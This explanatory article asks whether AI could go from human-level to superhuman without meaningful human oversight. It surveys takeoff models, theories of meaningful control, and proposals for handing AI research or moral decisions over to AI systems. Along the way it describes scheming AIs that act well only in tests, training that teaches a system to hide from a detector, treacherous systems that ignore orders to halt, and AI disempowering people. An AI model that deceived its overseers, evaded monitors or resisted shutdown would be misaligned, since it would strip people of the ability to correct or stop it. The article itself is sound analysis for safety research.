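# Could AI pass from human-level to superhuman without a period of meaningful human oversight?

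## What would it mean to skip human oversight?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly use their own AI systems for the research and engineering that produce the next ones, a practice called AI R&D automation. If those systems come to match skilled human researchers, they might build far more capable successors, which might then build even more capable ones. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. They disagree about how fast it would run, how far it would go, and whether people would still understand the systems and be able to stop or redirect them while AI passed from human-level to superhuman.

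### How developers make a model, and where people decide

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. It is a very large neural network, which is a set of adjustable numbers used to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers set these numbers by training the network. In the first stage, pretraining, a program feeds the network an enormous body of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting the next fragment. This takes many thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The industry calls the hardware and the time on it "compute". In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug or proving a theorem, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more common.

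Developers choose the data, tasks and graders that shape a model's behaviour rather than writing that behaviour by hand, and then test the finished model to find out how it behaves. Alignment is the problem of getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking.

People enter this process when they decide how large a model to train, on what data and with how much compute, and again when they decide during a run whether to continue. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Constellation Research, a technology analyst firm, quoted OpenAI as saying that it had paused reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks that summer and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

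The remaining decision is whether to deploy, and it is made in two steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates internal deployment, when the company's own staff use a model, from external deployment to customers. Internal deployment matters more for the passage to superhuman AI because a model used inside the company can help build its successor before anyone outside has seen either.

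### Human-level and superhuman

Human-level AI does the work of human experts about as well as they do. AI research is the work that matters most for oversight. Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, far outperforms both the best individuals and large human organisations at most cognitive work. The oversight period is the time when AI is at or above human level in AI research and people still have meaningful oversight of it.

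*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses different thresholds. It sets human level at the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks, well below that of a working AI researcher. It defines superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and that takes at most a tenth of the time. A system at expert level across a broad set of tasks falls between these thresholds. A takeoff, the passage from human-level to superhuman AI, has to cross most of this wide gap.

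"Human-level" is a range partly because machine abilities are uneven. Genewein and colleagues point out that current models already exceed people in many respects, so the first system to reach the human median on most tasks will be far above it on some. Such a system might write code faster than any engineer but pick research directions worse than a doctoral student. Its average might be human-level even though it resembles no human researcher at any single skill. The human level also rises as better tools let people get more done.

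Forecasts of human-level AI depend heavily on how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2047, and the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, by 2116. Forecasters have since moved to earlier dates, but the survey put 69 years between two milestones that a newspaper might equally call human-level AI. An oversight period would therefore have no clear start date, and people could still be arguing halfway through it about whether it had begun.

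### The intelligence explosion and its timescale

The argument that AI might race through this range is older than any system that could do it. I. J. Good, a British statistician, set it out in the 1960s. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first such machine would be the last invention that people needed to make. (Writers now use the phrase for any AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less.)

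Good attached a condition that people who quote him often drop, which is that the machine must be docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. The condition is strange because Good expected the machine, rather than people, to work out the controls. He offered no view about the later machines, which earlier machines would design, and wrote, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He nonetheless believed that human survival depended on building the first machine early.

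The argument gives no timescale. A machine able to design a better one might still need ten years and a new chip factory to build it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs, or transitions from human-level to superhuman AI, by how long they take. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. People now use the terms more loosely, and a fast takeoff commonly means one that takes months or less, while a slow one takes years or decades.

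Bostrom reasoned from a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to climb once AI reached human level, because success would draw in money and talent. He expected it to climb faster after what he called crossover, when most of the effort comes from the AI itself. An ordinary company is far from crossover. In the summary's example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, Google saves 0.05% of its labour, and its next improvement arrives almost no sooner. An AI system that did most of a laboratory's research would speed up its own improvement far more. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, but he could not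 rule out a slow one.

The summary's author did not find the case convincing. Bostrom had suggested that a new human-level machine might leap ahead by reading the whole internet or buying much more hardware. One objection in the discussion below the summary was that developers would surely have used up such easy gains on the way to human level. Developers did so, training language models on much of the internet, with very large amounts of hardware, long before the models could do expert work. The objection removes some of the reasons to expect a jump but does not address crossover. Later growth models replace recalcitrance with the returns to research effort, or *r*, which economists can try to measure. *r* is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

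Bostrom's durations matter for oversight because different people can act on different timescales. In a takeoff of minutes or days, only arrangements made beforehand would help much. A takeoff of months would give a company time to stop a run and investigate, and perhaps a government time to issue an order, but legislation and treaties usually take years.

### What makes oversight meaningful

Meaningful oversight requires more than time, and Good never spelled out what he meant by control. The most careful account of control comes from a dispute in the 2010s, when campaigners and governments argued that people must keep "meaningful human control" over weapons that select their own targets. The phrase won wide support, although policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018)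 proposed two necessary conditions.

They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts of its surroundings, reliably enough that it would have acted differently had those reasons or facts been different. They give the example of an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without error by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A record of good behaviour therefore does not show that a system is tracking the right thing.

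A system can also track a person's immediate reasons but not their longer-term ones. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies this distinction to AI agents, which may carry out each instruction perfectly (send this draft, schedule that meeting) while failing the longer-term aims behind it. In AI research, an agent might raise a model's test score as instructed without giving the model the skill that researchers wanted the score to indicate.

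The other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and the same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon, so no one meets both requirements. The same split could occur between an AI company's researchers and its executives.

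In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) uses the example of the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Naming the safety driver as the responsible party would not have been enough for tracing, because the driver would also have needed suitable training and a car designed so that a person could act on that responsibility in practice. Kozlovski also notes that the framework leaves open whether people must understand only a system's typical behaviour or also its inner logic. This is a problem for frontier models because developers know a good deal about how their models behave in tests and much less about why. If control requires understanding the inner logic, probably no frontier model today is under meaningful human control.

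The account does not, however, require a person at the controls every minute, because people can exercise control beforehand through design and rules. An AI research project that ran for a week without anyone touching it could pass. Control also does not guarantee good results. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it. Conversely, a superhuman system that served human interests faithfully, but that no human understood, would fail on tracing however well things turned out. Losing oversight is therefore different from suffering a catastrophe, even if it makes one more likely.

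A simpler, five-part test is more useful for judging an AI developer. People need knowledge of what the system is doing, good enough judgement to tell whether it is acceptable, authority to stop or change it, the means to do so, and time to act before the outcome is irreversible. Strength in one part does not make up for the absence of another. For example, OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output across the company's research computers within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Such a system would be a strong means of stopping a model, but the 35 seconds do not include the time people need to notice a problem and judge whether to intervene.

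Suppose a reviewer must approve each change that AI agents propose to the training code for the next model, and the agents submit 400 changes a day. Over eight hours, the reviewer has 72 seconds for each change and sees only a summary that the agents wrote. The reviewer approves all 400, so the company's records show human approval of every change. The reviewer had the authority to reject changes, since a rejection would have stood, and a button as the means of doing so, but lacked knowledge of the code, any independent basis for judging it, and time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a phrase for work like this: "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". This tendency is common. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* describes operators with too little information and time who tend to accept whatever an automated system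 proposes.

A reviewer who approved all 400 changes did not necessarily fail, because all of them might have been fine. The reviewer failed if they would have approved a bad change too, and a company can test for this by planting some bad ones.

### Four readings of "skip"

People who say that AI might skip human oversight can mean different things. Most literally, they mean that AI goes from clearly below human researchers to far above them with no period in between, as in Bostrom's minutes-to-days takeoff. A milder version is conceivable because AI abilities are uneven. A system held back by one missing skill could acquire it when it is already superhuman at nearly everything else.

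An interval may also exist but be too short to act in. The time needed depends on who has to act and what they have to do. A company with a working halt system can stop a job quickly but may need weeks to find out what went wrong. A year could pass before a legislature acts.

Even if AI stayed at human level for years, oversight could be nominal, with reviewers approving work they cannot follow and committees signing reports that AI systems drafted. This case is the hardest to recognise from outside because every formal step still takes place. It is also the case where scalable oversight would help most, if it works. The term covers methods meant to let people, often with help from AI, supervise systems more capable than themselves.

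Finally, people may hand over control by choice. In a handoff, also known as deference, a developer or a government deliberately lets AI systems build their successors and make the main safety decisions. It might do this after years of careful testing or in a panic about a rival. Much then depends on whether the systems stay corrigible, meaning that they accept correction, retraining or shutdown from the people responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person knowingly chose a random method and has to answer for the result, as would whoever orders a handoff. But the person tossing the coin knows both possible outcomes, whereas the people who approve the first system in a handoff may understand that system and know almost nothing about the third or fourth one it leads to.

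## Which designs would take people out of control?

A developer could hand over control in several ways, and each leaves people with different decisions. In some designs, people choose a goal, start the system and never intervene again. In others, they approve only the first of a series of AI systems, or they keep the power to stop the work but no longer know what is being done. An early proposal, from 2004, replaced continuing supervision with a prediction of what people would want.

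### Predicting people's wishes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal a developer should give a superintelligence, assuming it could be made to pursue a chosen goal. He rejected any fixed list of moral principles, reasoning that the programmers would get some of them wrong and the AI would then enforce the mistakes forever.

Doing whatever people ask also has a problem, because they may be mistaken about how to get what they want. In Yudkowsky's example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would have asked for that box if he had known where the diamond was. Extrapolating a person's volition means predicting what they would choose if they knew more, thought more and were closer to the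 person they wish they were.

Yudkowsky wanted an AI to do this for everyone alive and to act where the predicted wishes agreed. A strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, and forbidding something would take less agreement than bringing something about. (He was already doubting these weightings before he finished the essay.)

Almost all the human decisions come at the start. Programmers write the procedure for estimating volition, called the "initial dynamic", and may adjust it for years. Early in its development, the AI leaves a question open and calls a programmer, or shuts down, whenever its predictions are too uncertain or contradictory. Before the final launch, the programmers might also appoint a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or reject it. Yudkowsky was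 unsure about this step because he expected any good future to contain things that would horrify people today, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800. He asked whether people in the past should be able to veto the future.

Nobody supervises the AI after launch. It first works out what procedure people would want instead of the initial one, so it might replace itself with a legislature, a different AI or nothing.

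Yudkowsky nonetheless believed that the design kept humankind in charge of its own destiny. If people's extrapolated wishes were against running the AI, it would shut itself down, and as people grew wiser their actual votes would count for more. But the shutdown depends on the AI's own estimate of those wishes. If a crowd demanded that it stop, the AI would treat the demand only as evidence of the crowd's extrapolated wishes, and could carry on if it predicted that the crowd would come to regret stopping. The AI might track human reasons very well, but if its estimate were wrong, nobody could overrule it.

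Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later entry in an online reference work on alignment, recommends against trying this design first. It suggests that a project's first AI should probably carry out limited tasks, and that the project might consider extrapolated volition for its second.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

*Superintelligence 15*, another instalment of the reading group's summary of Bostrom's book, lists his main types of AI. An oracle only answers questions. A genie, his term for an AI that carries out limited tasks, follows a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be very long-range, as an AI implementing extrapolated volition would.

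With an oracle, people choose every question and decide what to do with every answer. With a genie, they choose each command, and if the genie can describe its plan in advance, they can also approve or reject it. With a sovereign, they choose the objective and make no further decisions.

These differences are less firm than they look. Bostrom thought there was only a fine line between genies and sovereigns. A genie told to "build a better version of yourself", for example, might work for years before it needed another command. He also pointed out that each type could do more or less what the others do. An oracle could explain how to build a sovereign, and people who ran the resulting code without understanding it would have made only one real decision, which was to run it.

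The summary describes oversight as a matter of degree. Checking in with an AI once a day might barely slow it down, but requiring a person to understand every decision about how it allocates its internal resources could make it too slow to compete with AIs that run unsupervised. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), competition may drive companies to delegate most of their software research to AI agents.

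A more basic limit of previews is that the genie cannot describe the whole future in a conversation, so it has to choose what to mention. It can warn people about a feature of its plan only if it suspects they might object. If it is wrong about their values and does not know where, it will probably leave the fatal detail out of the preview, and people will approve the plan.

### Three ways to hand over AI research

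Yudkowsky and Bostrom mostly asked what people should do with a superintelligence. Recent proposals start earlier, with AI systems about as good as human researchers, and address when people should let those systems take over the remaining work.

Suppose a developer has such a system, M1. In a one-time handoff, M1 receives the whole task of creating a safe superintelligence, and people's last technical decision is whether M1 is fit for it. In an iterated handoff, M1 only has to build a somewhat more capable system, M2, check it and pass the work on to it. M2 then does the same with M3. People vet M1, and perhaps the method M1 will use to vet M2, but they have no part in choosing M3.

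The remaining strategy is to ask M1 whether people should trust it with either of those jobs. M1 might run experiments and report the results as well as give an opinion. People formally keep the final decision, but if they follow M1's advice because they cannot assess it, they have already deferred to M1. A dishonest M1 would have a strong incentive to recommend itself, and an honest one might miss a danger that nobody thought to ask about.

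Advocates of these strategies compare them with continued human oversight rather than with perfect safety. People leak secrets, make mistakes and stop responding to alarms that are usually false. On this view, a developer should hand over to M1 once it is more trustworthy than the people it replaces and more capable at everything the job requires.

The developer could test M1's capability by leaving a year of published safety research out of its training data and seeing whether it rediscovers the main results. Trustworthiness is harder to test because M1 might behave well only during tests. Even a system that met both conditions could fail badly, because it could be safer than human overseers and still not avoid the disaster they were heading for.

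The handoff might also happen without anyone deciding on it. If AI agents finish 10,000 tasks a day that would each take a person four hours, a hundred reviewers working eight-hour days have less than five minutes for each task. The company could still require a human signature on every deployment, but in practice its safety would already depend on the agents.

### The case for deferring to barely capable systems

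Ryan Greenblatt makes the fullest case for a handoff in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to get useful work from AI systems that may not be trustworthy. In the handoff he describes, people would defer to AIs even on strategic decisions and on managing outside dangers, such as rival AI projects.

He is writing mainly about a developer in a rush, for whom he thinks deference is probably the best option left. He also assumes that the developer has separately ruled out scheming, in which an AI system behaves well in tests while secretly pursuing its own goals. That is a large assumption, and he says that ruling out scheming is most of the difficulty in becoming highly confident that a handoff will go well.

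Greenblatt would hand over to AI systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. The job already requires high capability, because the systems must be able to take over safety research, put its results into practice and set strategy, including on questions where nobody can check the answers. But he would not wait for systems qualitatively smarter than the best human experts. Smarter systems are more likely to scheme undetected, their work is harder for people to judge, and they would do more harm if someone stole them or the handoff went wrong.

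Greenblatt expects a smarter system to save little time overall, because people will need at least a few months before the handoff to make it safe. Suppose that preparation takes 90 days and the work that follows would take human experts a year. A system 20 times as fast as people does that work in 18 days, and one 500 times as fast does it in less than a day, so the total falls only from 108 days to 91. The slower system can also decide for itself whether to build a smarter one, and it can give the question much more thought than people could in the same time.

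His other reason is a worry that developers will keep raising capabilities, possibly using safety as an excuse, and put off preparing a handoff because a handoff sounds more frightening.

The first systems would not have to be perfect if they made their successors better. Greenblatt calls this condition the "basin of good deference". A system is in the basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make each later generation more so without causing a catastrophe. Small flaws then shrink over the generations, whereas outside the basin they grow. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but he does not know how hard it is to get into. People could compensate for some of the early systems' weaknesses, for instance by continuing to make the strategic choices until a later generation could make them well.

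Staying in the basin takes work beyond what it takes to raise capabilities. Greenblatt thinks this extra work could be negligible or ten times the effort that goes into capabilities. Less careful rivals catch up while the AI systems do it, so the developer needs a lead. Greenblatt tentatively estimates that, after a good start, the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month.

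The estimate assumes a good start. If the chance of a good start were 50%, the chance of getting one and then succeeding would be only about 45%. Developers would also find it hard to tell whether they had got one. Their tests would have to show how systems behave on work that people cannot check, and at a scale too expensive to rehearse even once. Some of the most important actions, such as building a smarter AI, are too dangerous to try in a test.

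Greenblatt says buying more time would be much better. He expects testing to be "a huge mess" if developers have to do it in a few months while capabilities are rising, and much easier if they have a few years. If time is short enough, he thinks it could make sense to defer even to systems that are probably scheming, which suggests he thinks the alternatives could be very bad.

### Handing over moral questions too

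In Greenblatt's plan, people still decide questions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth in the long run. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually hand over most of these decisions too.

The argument is that AI systems could be more virtuous than people, because developers can train them for virtue, as well as more intelligent and quicker to respond to a fast-changing world. As technology becomes more powerful, moral mistakes do more harm. In population ethics, for example, a future filled with vast numbers of barely happy beings might be close to ideal under a theory that values total welfare, but actively bad under one that counts an additional life as good only if its welfare exceeds some critical level. Philosophers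 have not settled which theory is right, and Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people would act on the answer even if an AI found it.

The AIs in this plan would therefore revise their own values in response to moral arguments. Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for handing most decisions to them. People should have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming. The AIs should be good at moral philosophy, willing to change their values, and stable enough to change them only for good reasons. They should also have done well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company, and be immensely more intelligent than people.

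The last condition conflicts with Greenblatt's advice to hand over early. While they waited for the conditions to be met, people would have to keep control of vastly superior systems, which would be the hardest to control.

One objection is that such a handoff would disenfranchise people. Bentham's Bulldog replies that most future minds may be digital, so leaving humans in charge could disenfranchise far more minds. People might keep the resources near Earth while AIs decided how to use distant space. The post also compares a handoff to representative democracy, in which voters give up most decisions. But voters can remove their representatives, whereas this handoff would end with AIs in control of the legal system.

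Revisable values also make oversight harder, because people who cannot follow an AI's argument for a surprising moral conclusion cannot tell whether it has learned something or its values have drifted. Greenblatt prefers corrigible systems partly because they keep options open. He considers building an AI that directly pursues good outcomes, sometimes called an aligned sovereign, a substantially worse plan by default.

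### The sweet spot, and whether a design could jump over it

AI systems could do a great deal of safety work before anyone had to trust them with power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, more capable AI speeds up the development of still more capable AI. In the safety loop, people use AI that is safe for now to improve alignment research, risk measurement and their ability to restrain dangerous development, which lets them use the next, stronger systems safely. He hopes the safety loop can outpace or restrain the capability loop.

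The best conditions for this are in what he calls the "sweet spot", where AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. People still choose the projects, judge the results and hold the power to stop. The "spicy zone" lies beyond the sweet spot. AI systems there could disempower people, who depend on them not to want to. Greenblatt's full deference takes place in this zone, because by his definition nobody would have control if the systems turned out to be badly misaligned. Developers could prepare for full deference, or look for an alternative to it, while they are still in the sweet spot.

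The time available there depends on its width and on the pace of progress:

time in the sweet spot = (capability at which AI could disempower people − capability at which AI greatly helps safety) / speed of progress

A gap that would take a year to cross at one pace would take about five weeks at ten times that pace. A design that automates AI research and doesn't slow down could therefore effectively skip the sweet spot. In an iterated handoff, M1 might be in the sweet spot and M3 well beyond it, and the AI systems would have decided how long to stay there.

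The gap could also be zero or negative, if AI became able to disempower people before it could help much with safety. In that case, slowing down would not help. Developers would need stronger precautions, such as better computer security, to raise the capability level at which AI became dangerous.

Greenblatt worries that deference might require systems that learn from limited experience as efficiently as top experts do. Such a system could train on far more experience than any person gets in a lifetime and might become very superhuman in less than a month. He guesses that deference does not require such efficient learning, but he is not confident, and he says this doubt makes deference look substantially less attractive.

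Carlsmith does not claim that people will benefit from a sweet spot. Developers might be unable to tell that they were in it, or unable to get good safety work out of systems capable of doing it. AI might also be able to automate capability research well before it could automate safety research. Carlsmith's picture of capability as a single line is a simplification, because AI abilities are uneven. But the unevenness can also help. AI might become useful for negotiating agreements between rivals before it could do alignment research, so a developer who missed one opportunity might still have others.

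### Whether alignment has to come first

Critics object that a safe handoff requires developers to have already solved the hard part of alignment. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues, who say such plans contain an "ordering error" because developers need aligned AI before they can safely use AI to solve alignment.

Developers can train a system to do tasks whose results people can check, such as writing code that passes a test. But if people cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones, training on their ratings makes the problem worse, because it will produce arguments that people like. A developer who asked the resulting system whether to trust it would get a persuasive answer, whether or not it was true.

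The usual reply is that people can bootstrap instead of aligning a superintelligence directly. They need a first system, at about the level of human experts, that is honest and careful enough to build and check a slightly better one, which can then do the same. Because each step is small, the evidence gathered at one level should mostly still apply at the next. Greenblatt guesses that most of the difficulty is in getting systems that safely match top experts over a period such as a month, and that extending this to a decade of work is easier.

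Researchers at Anthropic believe that, even without further breakthroughs, developers could almost entirely remove the risk of unwittingly giving misaligned systems at about human-expert level the chance to do severe harm. Developers would build many largely independent defences, including tests in which people try to provoke bad behaviour and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. This is a developer's forecast about its own methods, and it covers only the first system in the chain.

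Small steps help only if each generation repairs the errors it inherits. If each generation has a 98% chance of passing on good alignment and nobody can repair a failure, the chance that alignment survives ten generations is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. In the basin of good deference, the risk at each step would fall as the systems got better at checking their successors, and the chance that alignment survives could stay much higher. Nobody has yet shown which of these patterns real systems would follow.

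Bootstrapping also depends on catching a first system that only pretends to be aligned. If a detector finds signs of scheming and the developer trains the system until they disappear, the training may have removed the scheming or taught the system to hide it. It is safer to keep the detector out of training and use it only to compare systems produced in different ways, although repeated selection can eventually favour systems that fool it.

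The objection seems right about full deference, which requires a solution for the first system. It is weaker against work in the sweet spot, where people can use systems they do not trust as long as they can check enough of what those systems produce. Experiments on whether weaker overseers can supervise stronger systems could help show how much people can check.

### What corrigibility would preserve

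Greenblatt wants the systems that take over to remain corrigible to some group of people or to a structure that people ultimately run, such as part of the US government. The systems would follow that group's orders, be honest with it and let it change the specification that governs them. They would also try to stop anyone, including the AIs they built, from manipulating the group. The group could in principle halt the project at any time.

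A human oversight body that met monthly would have authority over the AI systems and, if they obeyed, the means to use it. It would know little about the work except what the systems reported, and it might have no independent way to judge the reports. At 50 times human speed, the systems would do about four years of work between meetings.

The group's power to stop the systems would protect against honest mistakes much better than against treachery, since a treacherous system would not obey. That power still matters, because if truthful reports showed the project heading somewhere people disliked, they could turn it back. They could do this without being able to check the systems' work, just as a client can dismiss a lawyer without being able to check the lawyer's reading of the case.

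But a client who dismisses a lawyer can hire another, and the profession, the courts and other clients help expose bad lawyers. A group that had deferred to the most capable AI systems in existence might have nobody else to consult. It would still have the right to change course but very little basis for deciding when to use it. Its oversight would therefore no longer be meaningful.

A developer could avoid some of this by requiring each generation of AI to wait until people, with whatever help they could trust, understood the next one. That might add months per generation, and a developer who could spare that time would have less reason to hand over to AI at all.

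## How short could the passage from human-level to superhuman be?

Whether a developer could spare months to check each generation of AI depends on how long the whole passage from human-level to superhuman takes. No AI system has yet made that passage across most cognitive work, so the evidence is indirect. Some researchers have recorded how long machines took to overtake people at particular tasks. Others have used models from economics to work out what might happen once AI systems do the research that improves AI.

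### Past crossings of the human range

Chess programs took about 49 years to get from the level of a human beginner to beating everyone, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Go programs took more than 30 years, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), from the same series of historical case studies. In image classification, AI Impacts found that software took only three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

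The chess and Go figures start with beginners, whereas an oversight period would start when AI reaches the level of professional researchers. After passing the best human players, chess programs took about 11 more years to reach their highest level as of 2020, and Go programs took three.

More recently, AI went from far below human level to a perfect score within months on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. When the nonprofit ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, its paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that people could solve every game and that frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, a result that ARC Prize verified and that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

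A model's score depends on its harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes as the software that controls what tools a model can reach and what it remembers between requests. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the harness preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar gap for an earlier model. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described a model that had already solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics but did badly on the benchmark's games. With the two settings changed, it finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had passed the first.

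So part of the rise between March and November probably came from better software around the models rather than better models. This complicates oversight, because a developer who tests a system in a poor setup might believe it is well below human level when different settings would put it above.

AI's progress on narrow tasks shows that human level is not a natural stopping place and that a machine can pass it in months. This progress is much weaker evidence about general ability. A game has a definite score, so a developer can keep adjusting the model and its software until the score rises. Some AI research tasks also have definite scores, such as how fast a program runs, but choosing what to study does not. Machine abilities also remain uneven. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's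 research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

People did most of the research behind all these crossings. If AI systems did it instead, the pace could change during the crossing itself.

### How AI research could speed itself up

AI software here means everything in an AI system except the chips: the network design, the training methods, the data and the tools around the model. Better software lets a developer do the same work with less compute, or work that no earlier system could do.

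Suppose a developer has AI systems that match its own researchers. It runs many copies of them, and they find better software. The same chips can then run more copies, or more capable ones, which find further improvements, so the loop can continue without new chips.

The first step alone could be very large because training a model takes far more compute than running it. The blog Planned Obsolescence calculated the difference for GPT-4 when the model was new. Training took an estimated 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ a second over four months. Producing one token, a fragment of a word, took about 10¹² operations, so the training chips could produce about 3 million tokens a second. That is enough to run 300,000 tasks at once at ten tokens a second each.

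The post then imagined a GPT-6 as good at AI research as the average OpenAI researcher, and estimated that OpenAI's research workforce would grow from hundreds to tens of millions. The real GPT-6 arrived in September 2026 without fully matching those researchers, but the workforce estimate has held up. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. If a researcher's daily work takes half a million tokens, that is enough for the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

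This assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as current models. Eth and Davidson (2025) warn in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the first such systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. If software efficiency doubled every six months, the rate they estimated in 2025, closing a thousandfold gap in efficiency would take five years, or less if AI were already speeding up the research.

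The passage could thus be very fast without any sudden leap in the abilities of a single model, because a steady trend can leave people little time if it runs at many times its usual speed. Planned Obsolescence made this point against people who were reassured by the steady improvement between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

### Software, chips and factories

The speed of the loop depends on what the AI systems are improving. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares the delays. A software improvement takes about three months if a developer has to train a new leading model, and much less if it can fine-tune an existing one. A better chip design takes many months to have its full effect, because factories can start making the new chip within weeks but might need a year to make as many chips as already exist. If AI systems and robots built more factories to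 increase the number of chips, each round would take years.

Davidson and colleagues describe three types of intelligence explosion. A software explosion needs only better software. An AI-technology explosion also needs AI to improve chip technology, and a full-stack explosion needs AI and robots to expand chip production as well.

They expect AI to take over software research first, because it is entirely digital and AI companies have plenty of data on how their own staff do it. Chip design relies on physical experiments and on specialised knowledge that experts pass on to apprentices. Making chips involves mining, transport and construction, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

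Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could improve by a factor of about 10¹³ before it reached effective physical limits. Better chip technology might add another factor of a million, and producing more chips on Earth a factor of 100,000. If capabilities keep rising with compute as they have recently, the software gain would equal about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

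The other explosions could still happen if the software loop were weak. But an explosion that had to wait for new chips or factories would give people many months or years to notice it, so the shortest passages depend on software.

### The returns to research effort

More AI researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the easiest improvements tend to come first. Eth and Davidson illustrate these opposing effects with a toy model in which progress consists of writing papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

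Suppose the next doubling takes three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. If each doubling keeps requiring 1.5 times as many papers as the last, each takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and the model reaches infinite efficiency after eight months in total. If instead the number of papers triples each time, from two to six to 18, the doublings take two months, three months and four and a half months, and progress slows. The tipping point comes when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

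The quantity *r*, the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative research effort, expresses the same contest for real research. Let *A* be software efficiency and *R* cumulative research effort, with both set to 1 on the day AI takes over the research. Then, by definition:

A = R^r

With fixed compute, the number of AI researchers is proportional to *A*, so they add to *R* at a rate proportional to *A*. The percentage growth rate of *R* is therefore proportional to A/R, and the growth rate of *A* is *r* times that. Replacing *R* with A^(1/r) gives:

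growth rate of A ∝ A / A^(1/r) = A^(1 − 1/r)

If *r* is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as the software improves. If *r* is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate. If *r* is below 1, the exponent is negative and growth slows.

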